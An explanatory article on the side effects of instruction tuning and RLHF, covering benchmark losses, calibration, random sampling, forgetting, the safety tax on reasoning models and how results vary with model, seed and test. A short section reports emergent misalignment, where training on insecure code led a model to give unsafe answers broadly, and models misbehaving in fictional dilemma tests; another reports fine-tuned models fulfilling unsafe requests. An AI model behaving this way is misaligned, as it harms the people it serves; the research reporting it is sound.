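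| HellaSwag (common sense) | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

In SQuADv2, the model answers questions about a passage and has to indicate when the passage doesn't contain the answer. DROP's questions require counting or comparison, such as finding the second-largest age group in a passage that lists the age groups in a city's population. Both tests use the F1 score described earlier, which falls when a response contains extra words. The translation score, BLEU, measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation.

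RLHF caused most of the drop on SQuADv2 and translation, where SFT had lowered scores by no more than seven points. On DROP with no examples in the prompt, SFT caused about 12 of the 14 points lost. Other scores rose. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if a passage supports a conclusion, accuracy with no examples went from 56% in GPT-3 to 70% after RLHF.

### Mixing in the old training text

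As mentioned earlier, the final InstructGPT model also trained on pretraining text during RLHF, to limit these losses. The researchers called this PPO-ptx, PPO being their reinforcement learning algorithm. In the same notation as before, the objective is:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

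The first average is the ordinary RLHF objective. The second is new and goes up when the model gives a higher probability to $z$, a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data, so it is the pretraining loss with the sign reversed. The weight $\gamma$ was 27.8. Adding the second average doubled the training time and hardly changed how much the labellers liked the responses.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, a larger KL penalty, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 as the reference. Even raising $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, did not fully restore performance on DROP and SQuADv2, and it sharply reduced the reward. On the same model, a $\gamma$ of 20 or more restored performance on both.

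This is probably because the two terms apply to different text. The KL penalty averages over responses to customers' prompts, so it hardly constrains what the model does with a census passage or a French sentence. It also penalizes every change to those responses, including the changes that the developers want. Pretraining text is far more varied, and training on it leaves the responses free to change. Similarly, the success of InstructReplay, described in the previous section, depended heavily on which text its KL term covered.

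PPO-ptx restored only part of the performance the largest model had lost. With examples in the prompt, its SQuADv2 score recovered completely, but the model remained 2 points below GPT-3 on DROP and 3 points below on translation. Without examples, its DROP score barely recovered, at 15.2 compared with GPT-3's 27.5.

### Erased or hidden?

The DROP scores also suggest that a model can score lower on a benchmark without losing the ability it tests. SFT cut the score from 27.5 to 15.8 when the prompt had no examples, but with four examples the SFT model did slightly better than GPT-3. Four examples can't teach a model to read and count, so SFT must have left that ability in place and changed how the model answered when the prompt didn't show the format. The losses from RLHF on SQuADv2 and translation persisted even with examples, so RLHF may have weakened the abilities themselves.

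Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, designed a test to separate the two cases. They tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the Alpaca instruction data for ten epochs. They then briefly trained the model from each stage of tuning on ordinary web text, using about as many tokens as one epoch of the instruction data. They chose passages that the original Llama already predicted well, so that this training would restore the model's familiarity with plain text without teaching it anything new.

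If a score returns to the base model's level after this treatment, the knowledge was only hidden; otherwise, the model has probably lost it. The 7B model recovered fully if it had been tuned for no more than about four epochs, and at first it did better than the base model. After more epochs, it stayed below the base model on both MMLU and ARC, a test of common-sense knowledge. The 13B model stopped recovering after only two epochs.

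Zhang and colleagues suspect that overconfidence and memorisation caused the lasting loss. In the later epochs, the models' answers became steadily more certain as their accuracy fell. The models could also reproduce more and more of the instruction data, even after the extra training on web text.

Either result of this test has another possible explanation. A model that doesn't recover might only need more web text, while one that does might have learned something new from the passages. The test can't rule out the second possibility because it compared the model with the original base model, not with a base model trained on the same passages. The effects were also small, with the 7B model's MMLU scores all between roughly 41% and 47%, but the result is still a reason to keep tuning short.

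Researchers can also look for hidden abilities by undoing part of the change that instruction tuning made to the weights, as Palit and colleagues did for facts. Undoing all of it restores the base model, so the result is informative if an ability returns while the model still behaves like an assistant.

### Choosing at random

Tuned models are bad at choosing at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it gave 42 78% of the time. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 about half the time.

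They measured the error as total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Here $p_i$ is how often the model should give outcome $i$, and $q_i$ is how often it does. A fair coin should land on heads half the time, but GPT-4o's imaginary coin came up heads in 85% of flips. The distance is therefore ½ × (0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35, which means 35 of every 100 flips would have to change to make the results fair. A model that always answered "heads" would score 0.5.

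To see what tuning contributed, the researchers asked base and tuned models to sample from five distributions, such as a fair coin and a 70–30 choice. With tuning, the average distance from the target distribution rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5 7B. On the fair coin, Llama's distance rose from 0.05 (a 55–45 split) to 0.41 (a 91–9 split). The models' increases followed the same order with a second random seed.

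The base models weren't good at this either, and all three failed on the more complicated five-way choices. Tuning helped in one case, cutting Llama's error on the 70–30 choice from 0.15 to 0.02.

More evidence suggests that the cause is instruction data and not just extra training. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued pretraining from the same base model on trillions more tokens, had an average distance of 0.17. In OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. This matches the earlier argument that rewarding right answers pushes a model to give its most likely answer every time. But DPO, the stage with the largest increase, raised the distance only slightly more than SFT did, so the reward can't be the whole cause.

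Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random, doesn't solve the problem. Temperature divides the gaps between the log-probabilities of possible answers. A 70–30 split between two answers requires a gap of about 0.85, but GPT-4o's gap was more than 14 on some targets. Reducing it to 0.85 would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's API allows at most 2.

This matters to researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of 100 imaginary people and had it answer opinion questions as each of them. They repeated a subset of cases 50 times, and in 57% of those GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. The combined answers were 0.46 away from those of real Americans, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4o was asked to estimate what share of the public would choose each answer.

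So the model has information about the distribution but doesn't use it when it answers as one imaginary person at a time. The survey result is better evidence for this than the results with artificial targets, where the prompt states the probabilities and the model can simply copy them. If an application needs a separate answer from each imaginary person, varying the order of the options and the wording of the question reduces the distance from 0.46 to 0.36.

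### Averaging the base and tuned weights

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) argue that the alignment tax should include loss of calibration as well as accuracy. They compared base and tuned versions of seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy rose in three models and fell in four, by 2.6 points at most, but calibration became much worse in all seven. On another test of expert knowledge, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy.

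They recovered some of the loss by mixing the two sets of weights, which takes no further training. In its simplest form, the mixture is:

$$\theta_{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

Each weight in the new model is an average of the two originals. If a weight is 0.2 in the base model and 0.6 in the tuned one, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 makes it 0.4. The researchers mainly used a version that follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line, but both worked. For Gemma 3 12B, the results were:

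| $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro calibration error | IFEval | Hard maths problems | Safety score (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 2.4 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 26.5 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 43.0 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 53.3 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

An equal mixture was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either original and had half the tuned model's calibration error, but it lost about 30 points on IFEval. With a $\lambda$ of 0.9, the model kept nearly all of its instruction-following and maths ability, and its calibration error fell by 10 points.

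But even that small step back towards the base model removed about two-thirds of the improvement in safety, and all of it in Qwen2.5 7B. Hu and colleagues reason that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. Their scores don't quite support this, as Qwen's mixtures scored 57.8 to 59.3 on the safety test and its base model scored 60.3. The differences are small, but a developer couldn't assume that a mixed model is safe enough to release.

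In the table, tuning lowered Gemma's score by about 2.5 points on MMLU-Pro but raised it by 58 points on IFEval and 40 on hard maths problems. Some of those gains probably arise because the base model struggles to answer in the expected form. Even so, few users would choose the base model as an assistant. The loss of calibration is harder to dismiss, because better answers don't help users see which answers to doubt.

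### The safety tax on reasoning models

Training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests can make it much worse at reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on s1.1-32B, a model that other researchers made by training Qwen 32B Instruct on worked reasoning. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every response has the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the responses contain long chains of thought.

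| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain weakened reasoning much less, but it also reduced harmful answers much less. The reasoning training itself had made the model less safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models often have safety weaknesses as bad as or worse than those of other models.

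*SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce this cost, defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it:

$$\text{safety tax} = \max\big(0,\; \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta)\big)$$

$\mathcal{J}_r$ is the model's reasoning performance, $\theta_0$ its weights before safety training and $\theta$ its weights afterwards. By this definition, the tax was 30.9 points for DirectRefusal and 7.1 for SafeChain. This attributes the whole drop to safety training, though fine-tuning on any narrow dataset might have caused some of it. Fine-tuning on a thousand harmless questions with equally short, identical reasoning would be a useful control. In the InstructReplay study, training on short factual answers also lowered maths scores, without any safety data.

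The results for two other reasoning models also suggest that the loss of accuracy depends on how well the data suits the model. Training on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy on GPQA by only 1 point, but its harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. A related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's responses, and Huang and colleagues suspect that familiar data reduces accuracy less. LIMO-32B lost 8 points of accuracy from SafeChain and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

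*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, so DirectRefusal's identical reasoning may have been a greater problem than its short length. The paper also describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the weights most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then trains it on moderately difficult questions using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

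### Why a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers

Reinforcement learning might help because the model trains on text it generates itself, which researchers call on-policy data. SFT uses responses from other sources, which the model might never have generated.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, trying dozens of settings for each method, then tested its older skills on six unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the model's scores on those benchmarks barely changed as it improved at the new task. With SFT, it could match that improvement only by forgetting a lot, especially in maths.

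Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model answers a science question with a correct short answer 40% of the time, a correct long answer 10% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 50%. If training only rewards correct answers, the model can keep short and long answers in their old 4:1 ratio, giving 80% short and 20% long. If it copies a dataset in which every answer is long, it has to write a long answer every time. Both models are now always right, but the KL divergence from the original model is 0.69 in the first case and 2.30 in the second.

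Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified setting in which an answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then converges to:

$$\pi^{\dagger} = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^{*} \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $P^{*}$ is the set of models that always answer correctly, and $\Pi$ is the set of models that training can reach. So the result is the always-correct model nearest to the original.

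They tested the explanation on a small network that sorted pictures of digits into odd and even. The network could label a 4 with any even digit, so there were many correct solutions. The further its outputs on this new task moved from the original ones, the more it forgot an older task, recognising items of clothing. This shift in outputs, measured by KL divergence, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models.

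The researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to what the network already did. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of data mattered more than the algorithm. Reinforcement learning's advantage over ordinary SFT didn't come from learning from wrong answers as well as right ones. A version that used only the model's right answers caused about as little forgetting, while a method that used right and wrong answers from other sources caused about as much as ordinary SFT.

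Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same difference between SFT and reinforcement learning in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting in most cases, so the penalty wasn't what protected the old skills. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT caused substantially less forgetting, and this took less computation than generating answers at every step.

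Two newer methods apply this idea when there are examples to learn from or no simple reward is available. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put an expert's example in the prompt of one copy of a model, which then teaches a second copy that hasn't seen the example. The second copy attempts the task and learns from the teacher's evaluation of its attempts. This method taught the model new tasks better than SFT did and caused less forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also uses a model as its own teacher to improve its programming. Plain SFT on that teacher's successful answers taught the model less and caused more forgetting.

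InstructGPT doesn't fit the view that reinforcement learning protects old skills. Its RLHF stage trained on the model's own responses and had a KL penalty, yet it lowered SQuADv2 and translation scores far more than SFT had. The kind of reward may explain this. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both rewarded correct answers, so once the model was right, further changes could not raise its reward. A reward model can nearly always give a slightly higher score to a slightly different response, so the model may keep changing. No experiment here compares the two kinds of reward directly, but tests with right-or-wrong rewards are not enough to conclude that reinforcement learning in general preserves old skills better than SFT.

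### Do larger models pay less?

Much of this evidence comes from small models. The comparisons of how well base and tuned models choose at random used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the experiments on reinforcement learning and forgetting used models with 8 billion or fewer, and the test for hidden knowledge used models with up to 13 billion. Weight averaging was tested on models with up to 27 billion parameters, and it worked better at that size than in the smallest models. The safety tax was found in a model with 32 billion.

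In the InstructGPT experiment, the losses in other abilities mostly grew with model size. RLHF without pretraining text lowered the SQuADv2 score, with no examples in the prompt, by 7 points in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 11 in the 6-billion one and 21 in the 175-billion one. On DROP, the losses were 3, 8 and 14 points. The losses grew because GPT-3's scores rose with size while the scores after RLHF stayed about the same.

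Outside researchers can test only the tuned versions of the leading commercial models. Jang and colleagues found that several of these also repeatedly pick the same number when asked for a random one, but without the base models they couldn't measure how much of this bias came from tuning.

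## How much do the effects vary with the model, the data and the test?

The side effects of tuning can change direction depending on the model or the test. Training on the same data has made one model much worse at following instructions and another better. Adding examples to a prompt has turned a tuned model's large deficit on a maths test into a small lead. Other effects show up in every run, so the variation doesn't justify dismissing all the results.

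### The starting model

To see how much depends on the model, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning*, trained three assistants on the same data. The assistants were Mistral 7B Instruct, OLMo 7B Instruct and Phi 3 Small Instruct, all with about 7 billion parameters. The data came from four public collections of tasks about tables, such as deciding whether a table of a golfer's results supports a statement about him. The vendors had already tuned all three models to follow instructions, so this experiment measures further fine-tuning. The IFEval scores were:

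| Training data | Mistral | OLMo | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 45.6% | 60.7% |
| TableLlama | 38.0% | 46.8% | 70.1% |
| TableLLM | 29.6% | 42.8% | 64.8% |
| TableBench | 31.8% | 45.2% | 63.3% |
| TableGPT | 31.4% | 48.9% | 70.0% |

Mistral lost more than 20 points with every dataset (26 on average), Phi gained with every dataset (6 on average), and OLMo hardly changed. Averaged over the models, the changes for the four datasets ranged only from −3 to −9 points. The data still made some difference, since all three models scored higher after training on TableLlama than after training on TableLLM.

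Deng and colleagues suggest that some models may be better at keeping old abilities while learning new ones, or that the table tasks may resemble examples from Phi's earlier training. They tested neither idea. Scores on MMLU barely changed, as in the InstructReplay experiments. MMLU requires no writing, so the damage to Mistral was probably in how it wrote its answers.

Results on TabFact also support this. The test asks whether a table supports or refutes a statement, so guessing would be right about half the time. After training on TableLLM, Mistral's score fell from 62% to 12%, while OLMo's rose from 38% to 41% and Phi's from 65% to 70%. Poor table reading can't explain a score as low as 12%. The scoring program counted a response as correct only if it contained the right label and not the wrong one, so a response that discussed both would fail even if its conclusion was correct.

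The original step from base model to assistant also affects models differently. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) gave models social situations in which a local custom conflicts with someone's own wishes. At a dinner in India, for example, a guest can wait for the host to begin or start eating while the food is hot. The model has to choose one, and neither counts as wrong.

Tuning made Llama 3.1 8B much more willing to allow the personal preference, and Qwen3 4B slightly more willing. It moved DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B towards the custom, and Mistral moved more. Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the developers' descriptions of their models. Meta says it trained Llama on human preferences for helpfulness and safety, while Mistral AI describes its model mainly as a demonstration of fine-tuning. The researchers call this evidence correlational. Each developer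 used its own base model and tuning data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Itzhak and colleagues did separate them for cognitive biases, by swapping the datasets.

The shifts towards custom could also come from models learning to understand the question, without any change in their values. The benchmark puts the two options in random order, so a base model that picked a letter without understanding the question would allow the preference about half the time. If tuning taught that model to understand the question, and it then usually chose the custom, its values would seem to have changed.

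### The wording of the data

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tested the effects of damaging training instructions. They tuned a small and a large base model from each of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families on about 123,000 examples. In different versions of the data, they deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions and left the responses unchanged.

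The effect on toxicity depended on the model. When all the instructions were damaged, the two small models became less toxic. The large Llama did better with three quarters of them damaged, and the large Qwen did better with none. On TruthfulQA, three of the four models gave more answers that were both true and informative after training on fully damaged instructions. The exception was the small Qwen, whose base version scored higher than every tuned version.

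Another, smaller experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and one dataset at a time. ToxiGen, the toxicity test, prompts the model to produce hateful text about particular groups.

| Training data | True and informative (TruthfulQA) | Toxic responses (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.5% | 85.4% |
| Dolly, original instructions | 32.8% | 87.4% |
| Dolly, a quarter of the words shuffled | 36.2% | 84.0% |
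| GPT4-Alpaca, original instructions | 60.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT4-Alpaca, all words shuffled | 61.3% | 90.2% |

Tuning on Dolly's original instructions made the model slightly less truthful and more toxic than the base model, while tuning with a quarter of the words shuffled made it more truthful and less toxic. But the two versions' TruthfulQA scores differ by only about 28 questions out of 817. The reported standard deviations are close to zero, which suggests that the researchers tested one trained model several times and did not repeat the training. Training with another seed might remove or reverse the difference.

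The choice of dataset affected truthfulness much more than scrambling the instructions did. The model trained on GPT4-Alpaca scored 27 points higher on TruthfulQA than the one trained on Dolly, while scrambling every instruction in GPT4-Alpaca changed its score by only a point. People wrote Dolly's responses, whereas GPT-4 wrote those in GPT4-Alpaca, which is also more than three times as large. The model seems to have learned much more from the responses than from the exact wording of the instructions. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that noise in the instructions may help by stopping a model from relying on particular phrasings.

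### Harmless data and unsafe answers

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even if the data contains nothing harmful. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general instruction datasets, and both models then gave more harmful responses on average. Other researchers found the same after training Llama 2 on primary-school maths problems. He, Xia and Henderson reported in 2024 that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to reduce safety the most.

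*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* tests how repeatable this effect is. The researchers trained a small Llama model and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, after removing any safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests, such as writing a death threat, that a model fulfilled, and this score rose every time.

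As a control, the researchers trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. This raised the harmfulness score much less, and with Dolly's questions the score fell after the first epoch. The training procedure alone therefore can't explain most of the effect, so the new responses must matter. This fits the earlier finding that models forget less when they learn from text they wrote themselves.

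However, it is unclear which versions of the models the researchers started from. The paper calls them instruction-tuned but links to the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B v0.3. A base model may leave an unsafe request unfulfilled because it doesn't answer requests of any kind. If the researchers used those versions, part of the rise in harmfulness came from the models learning to answer. The control wouldn't rule this out, because a model trained on its own poor answers is unlikely to learn to give better ones. Qi's experiments don't have this problem, because they started from models already trained as assistants.

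In contrast, GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after the researchers fine-tuned it on the same two datasets through OpenAI's service. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during training or when the model is in use. The loss of safety is therefore well supported for open models that people train themselves, but it doesn't necessarily occur when the vendor controls the training.

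### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on one narrow task can change behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code, and it then gave unsafe responses to questions that had nothing to do with code. Unlike in cases where harmless training reduces safety, the data here did contain bad behaviour, but only of one kind.

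Training a model to behave well in one situation can also improve its behaviour in others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving in a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite different from being in the situation. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the models' scores on it, but didn't improve their results in separate audits.

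Training does not usually bring such broad improvement. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The topic of a dataset is therefore a poor predictor of how broadly training on it will affect a model. Training on code changed answers about other subjects, while training on test-like dilemmas had little effect outside the test. To find side effects, a developer has to test the model on subjects very different from the training topic. A good score on questions that resemble the training data is weak evidence of general improvement.

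### The random seed

Results also vary between runs of the same setup. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, whose three Greek-language runs ended nearly 8 points apart, traced some of this variation to a single kind of answer. In their logic problems, the model has to label each statement true, false or unknown. In one case, changing only the seed cut the share of true statements that a model labelled correctly from 85% to 17%. It answered "unknown" instead, while its results on the other statements stayed the same. This looks like a shift in the model's default answer, but in the overall score it would look like a loss of reasoning ability.

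They also worked out how many runs a fair comparison of two training recipes would need:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^{2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of seeds for each recipe, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score across seeds, and $\Delta$ is the true difference between the recipes. The two constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. In their experiment, $\sigma$ was about 4.4 points. Confirming the largest difference they had seen between recipes, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs of each recipe. Confirming a difference of 3.2 points would have taken about 40 runs of each, and they didn't have the resources to do either.

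Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed, so small side effects take a great many runs to establish. Large ones take few. For example, one or two runs would be enough to detect Mistral's 20-point loss on IFEval if its scores varied across seeds as much as the Greek scores did. These figures are rough because the estimate of $\sigma$ comes from just three runs.

Some effects are so large that the seed hardly matters. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the original models never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts, even when the question was in Greek. After training, all three runs almost always produced reasoning in Greek. The seed affected how often the model was right but not the language it reasoned in.

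Testing a model once can also mislead, because most models choose their words partly at random. In the safety experiments, the researchers gave one fine-tuned Llama model the same request twice, asking for an insult aimed at Chinese and Asian students. It refused once, criticising the user as xenophobic, and wrote the insult the other time. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models fulfil more unsafe requests on average, but made no clear difference to the Mistral models.

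### The test

Whether tuning appears to damage mathematical ability can depend heavily on the test. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, testing each model with no worked examples in the prompt and again with eight.

| Model | No examples, base → tuned | Eight examples, base → tuned |
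|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% → 84.8% | 83.3% → 85.8% |
| SmolLM 3B | 86.5% → 72.0% | 93.3% → 90.1% |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7% → 61.9% | 73.9% → 81.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7% → 67.9% | 93.0% → 96.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% → 67.0% | 96.2% → 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% → 58.2% | 95.4% → 91.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.6% → 69.9% | 97.1% → 95.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% → 67.6% | 97.9% → 95.8% |

Without examples, seven of the eight base models beat their tuned versions. The largest gap was 32.67 points, for Llama 3 70B. With eight examples, four tuned models were ahead. The other four, including Llama 3 70B, were still behind their base models, but by less than 4 points.

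The large gaps don't show that tuning made the models worse at maths, because the researchers tested the two groups differently. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. The base models' attempts were fairly different from one another because each started with a different first token. The tuned models ran at a temperature of 0.05, which makes a model write almost the same thing every time, so their 20 attempts amounted to little more than one.

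A simplified calculation shows how much the number of attempts can matter. Suppose a base model has an 11% chance of solving each problem on a single attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts is right is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%. A tuned model that solves 58% of problems but gives the same answer every time still scores 58% after 20 attempts. It scores much lower than the base model on this measure, although it is about five times as accurate on a single attempt. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the true distortion is probably smaller.

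The instructions also required the tuned models to return their reasoning and answer in JSON, while the base models could write freely and a small language model then picked out their answers. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't apply the same sampling method to both groups, and make no claim about which part of tuning caused the gaps. Their results are useful evidence that base models can solve many of these problems given enough tries, but they don't measure how much tuning reduces performance.

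The researchers also found base models ahead on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. At least one of those scores may be a mistake, because the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories when the prompts contained no examples. That is very unlikely for two separately trained models.

Whether a side effect appears can depend on the program that grades the answers. On Math-500, a set of harder problems, the tuned Qwen3 8B scored 12.4 points below its base model with the standard grader, but both versions scored 83% with a grader called Math-Verify. Neither grader is fully reliable. Both rejected "C" where the answer key had "(C)", and Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model had used a different formatting command for the fraction.

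Results on tests of social behaviour can also depend on the prompt and the source of the scenarios. When Borah and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to balance customs and preferences, the tuned DeepSeek allowed the preference 24% of the time, up from 16%. The other models changed by about a percentage point, and Qwen's change was towards the custom. DeepSeek allowed preferences much more often in scenarios from one collection, while OLMo did so much more often in scenarios from another.

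Safety scores may also measure the wrong thing. When asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner, the fine-tuned Llama model replied with a vague prediction about the economy, but the evaluator counted the request as fulfilled.

### What a single comparison can prove

Comparing a model before and after tuning can show that the two versions differ on one test, but it can't by itself show that tuning generally has the same effect, or which part of the tuning was responsible. Each case below involves two comparisons that, taken separately, could have led researchers to opposite conclusions.

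| Study | Tuning and measure | One result | Opposite result | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | TableLlama data, IFEval | Mistral: 58.8% → 38.0% | Phi: 60.7% → 70.1% | Starting model |
| Borah and colleagues | Developers' own tuning, social choices | Llama and Qwen: towards preference | DeepSeek and Mistral: towards custom | Starting model and tuning data |
| Alajrami and colleagues | Dolly data on Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 33.5% → 32.8% | 33.5% → 36.2% | Word order in the instructions |
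| *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* | Alpaca and Dolly data, unsafe requests fulfilled | Open Llama and Mistral: more | GPT-4o-mini: fewer | Model, and perhaps the vendor's safeguards |
| Munjal and colleagues | Developer's own tuning of Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 97.7% → 67.9% | 93.0% → 96.1% | Examples in the prompt |

The controls a study needs depend on its claim. To claim that tuning generally weakens some ability, researchers need several starting models. They should also train each model on each dataset, as Deng and colleagues did, because otherwise they can't separate the model's effect from the data's. To claim that one training recipe is a few points better than another, they need to run each recipe with several seeds.

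Few teams can afford to test many models with many seeds. The safety researchers ask reviewers to weigh single runs on five models against five runs on one. For a general claim about large side effects, the evidence here favours testing more models. The average effect differed by about 32 points between models in the table-tuning experiment, while the standard deviation across seeds was 4.4 points in the Greek experiment. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different tests, but a team that spent its whole budget repeating the Mistral run could have become very sure of a result that doesn't hold for Phi.

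Any comparison between a base model and a tuned one also needs matched tests, with the same number of attempts, sampling method and grader for both models. Matching the prompt is harder, but researchers can test both models with a plain prompt and a chat prompt and report all four scores. If tuning appears harmful with only one of the prompts, it may have changed how the model answers rather than what it can do. Researchers should also read some of the responses to find correct answers that were marked wrong, for example because of a missing bracket.

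To find the cause of an effect, researchers need a control version of the training that keeps everything except the suspected cause. The safety experiments used Llama trained on its own answers, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos used random rewards. Reinforcement learning cut the share of their model's responses without the requested answer line from 24% to 2.5%. The same training with random rewards brought no such improvement, so the improvement must have come from what they rewarded, and not just from more training. The two versions should also train for the same number of steps, or an effect of the amount of training could be mistaken for an effect of the data.

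A company that only wants to know about its own model, like the insurer in the earlier example, can compare the fine-tuned model with the assistant it started from, using real requests from its staff. The insurer doesn't need to test how the same letters would affect Phi or Mistral. But the result applies only to the version tested, so the insurer has to repeat the test whenever it retrains the model, even on the same letters.
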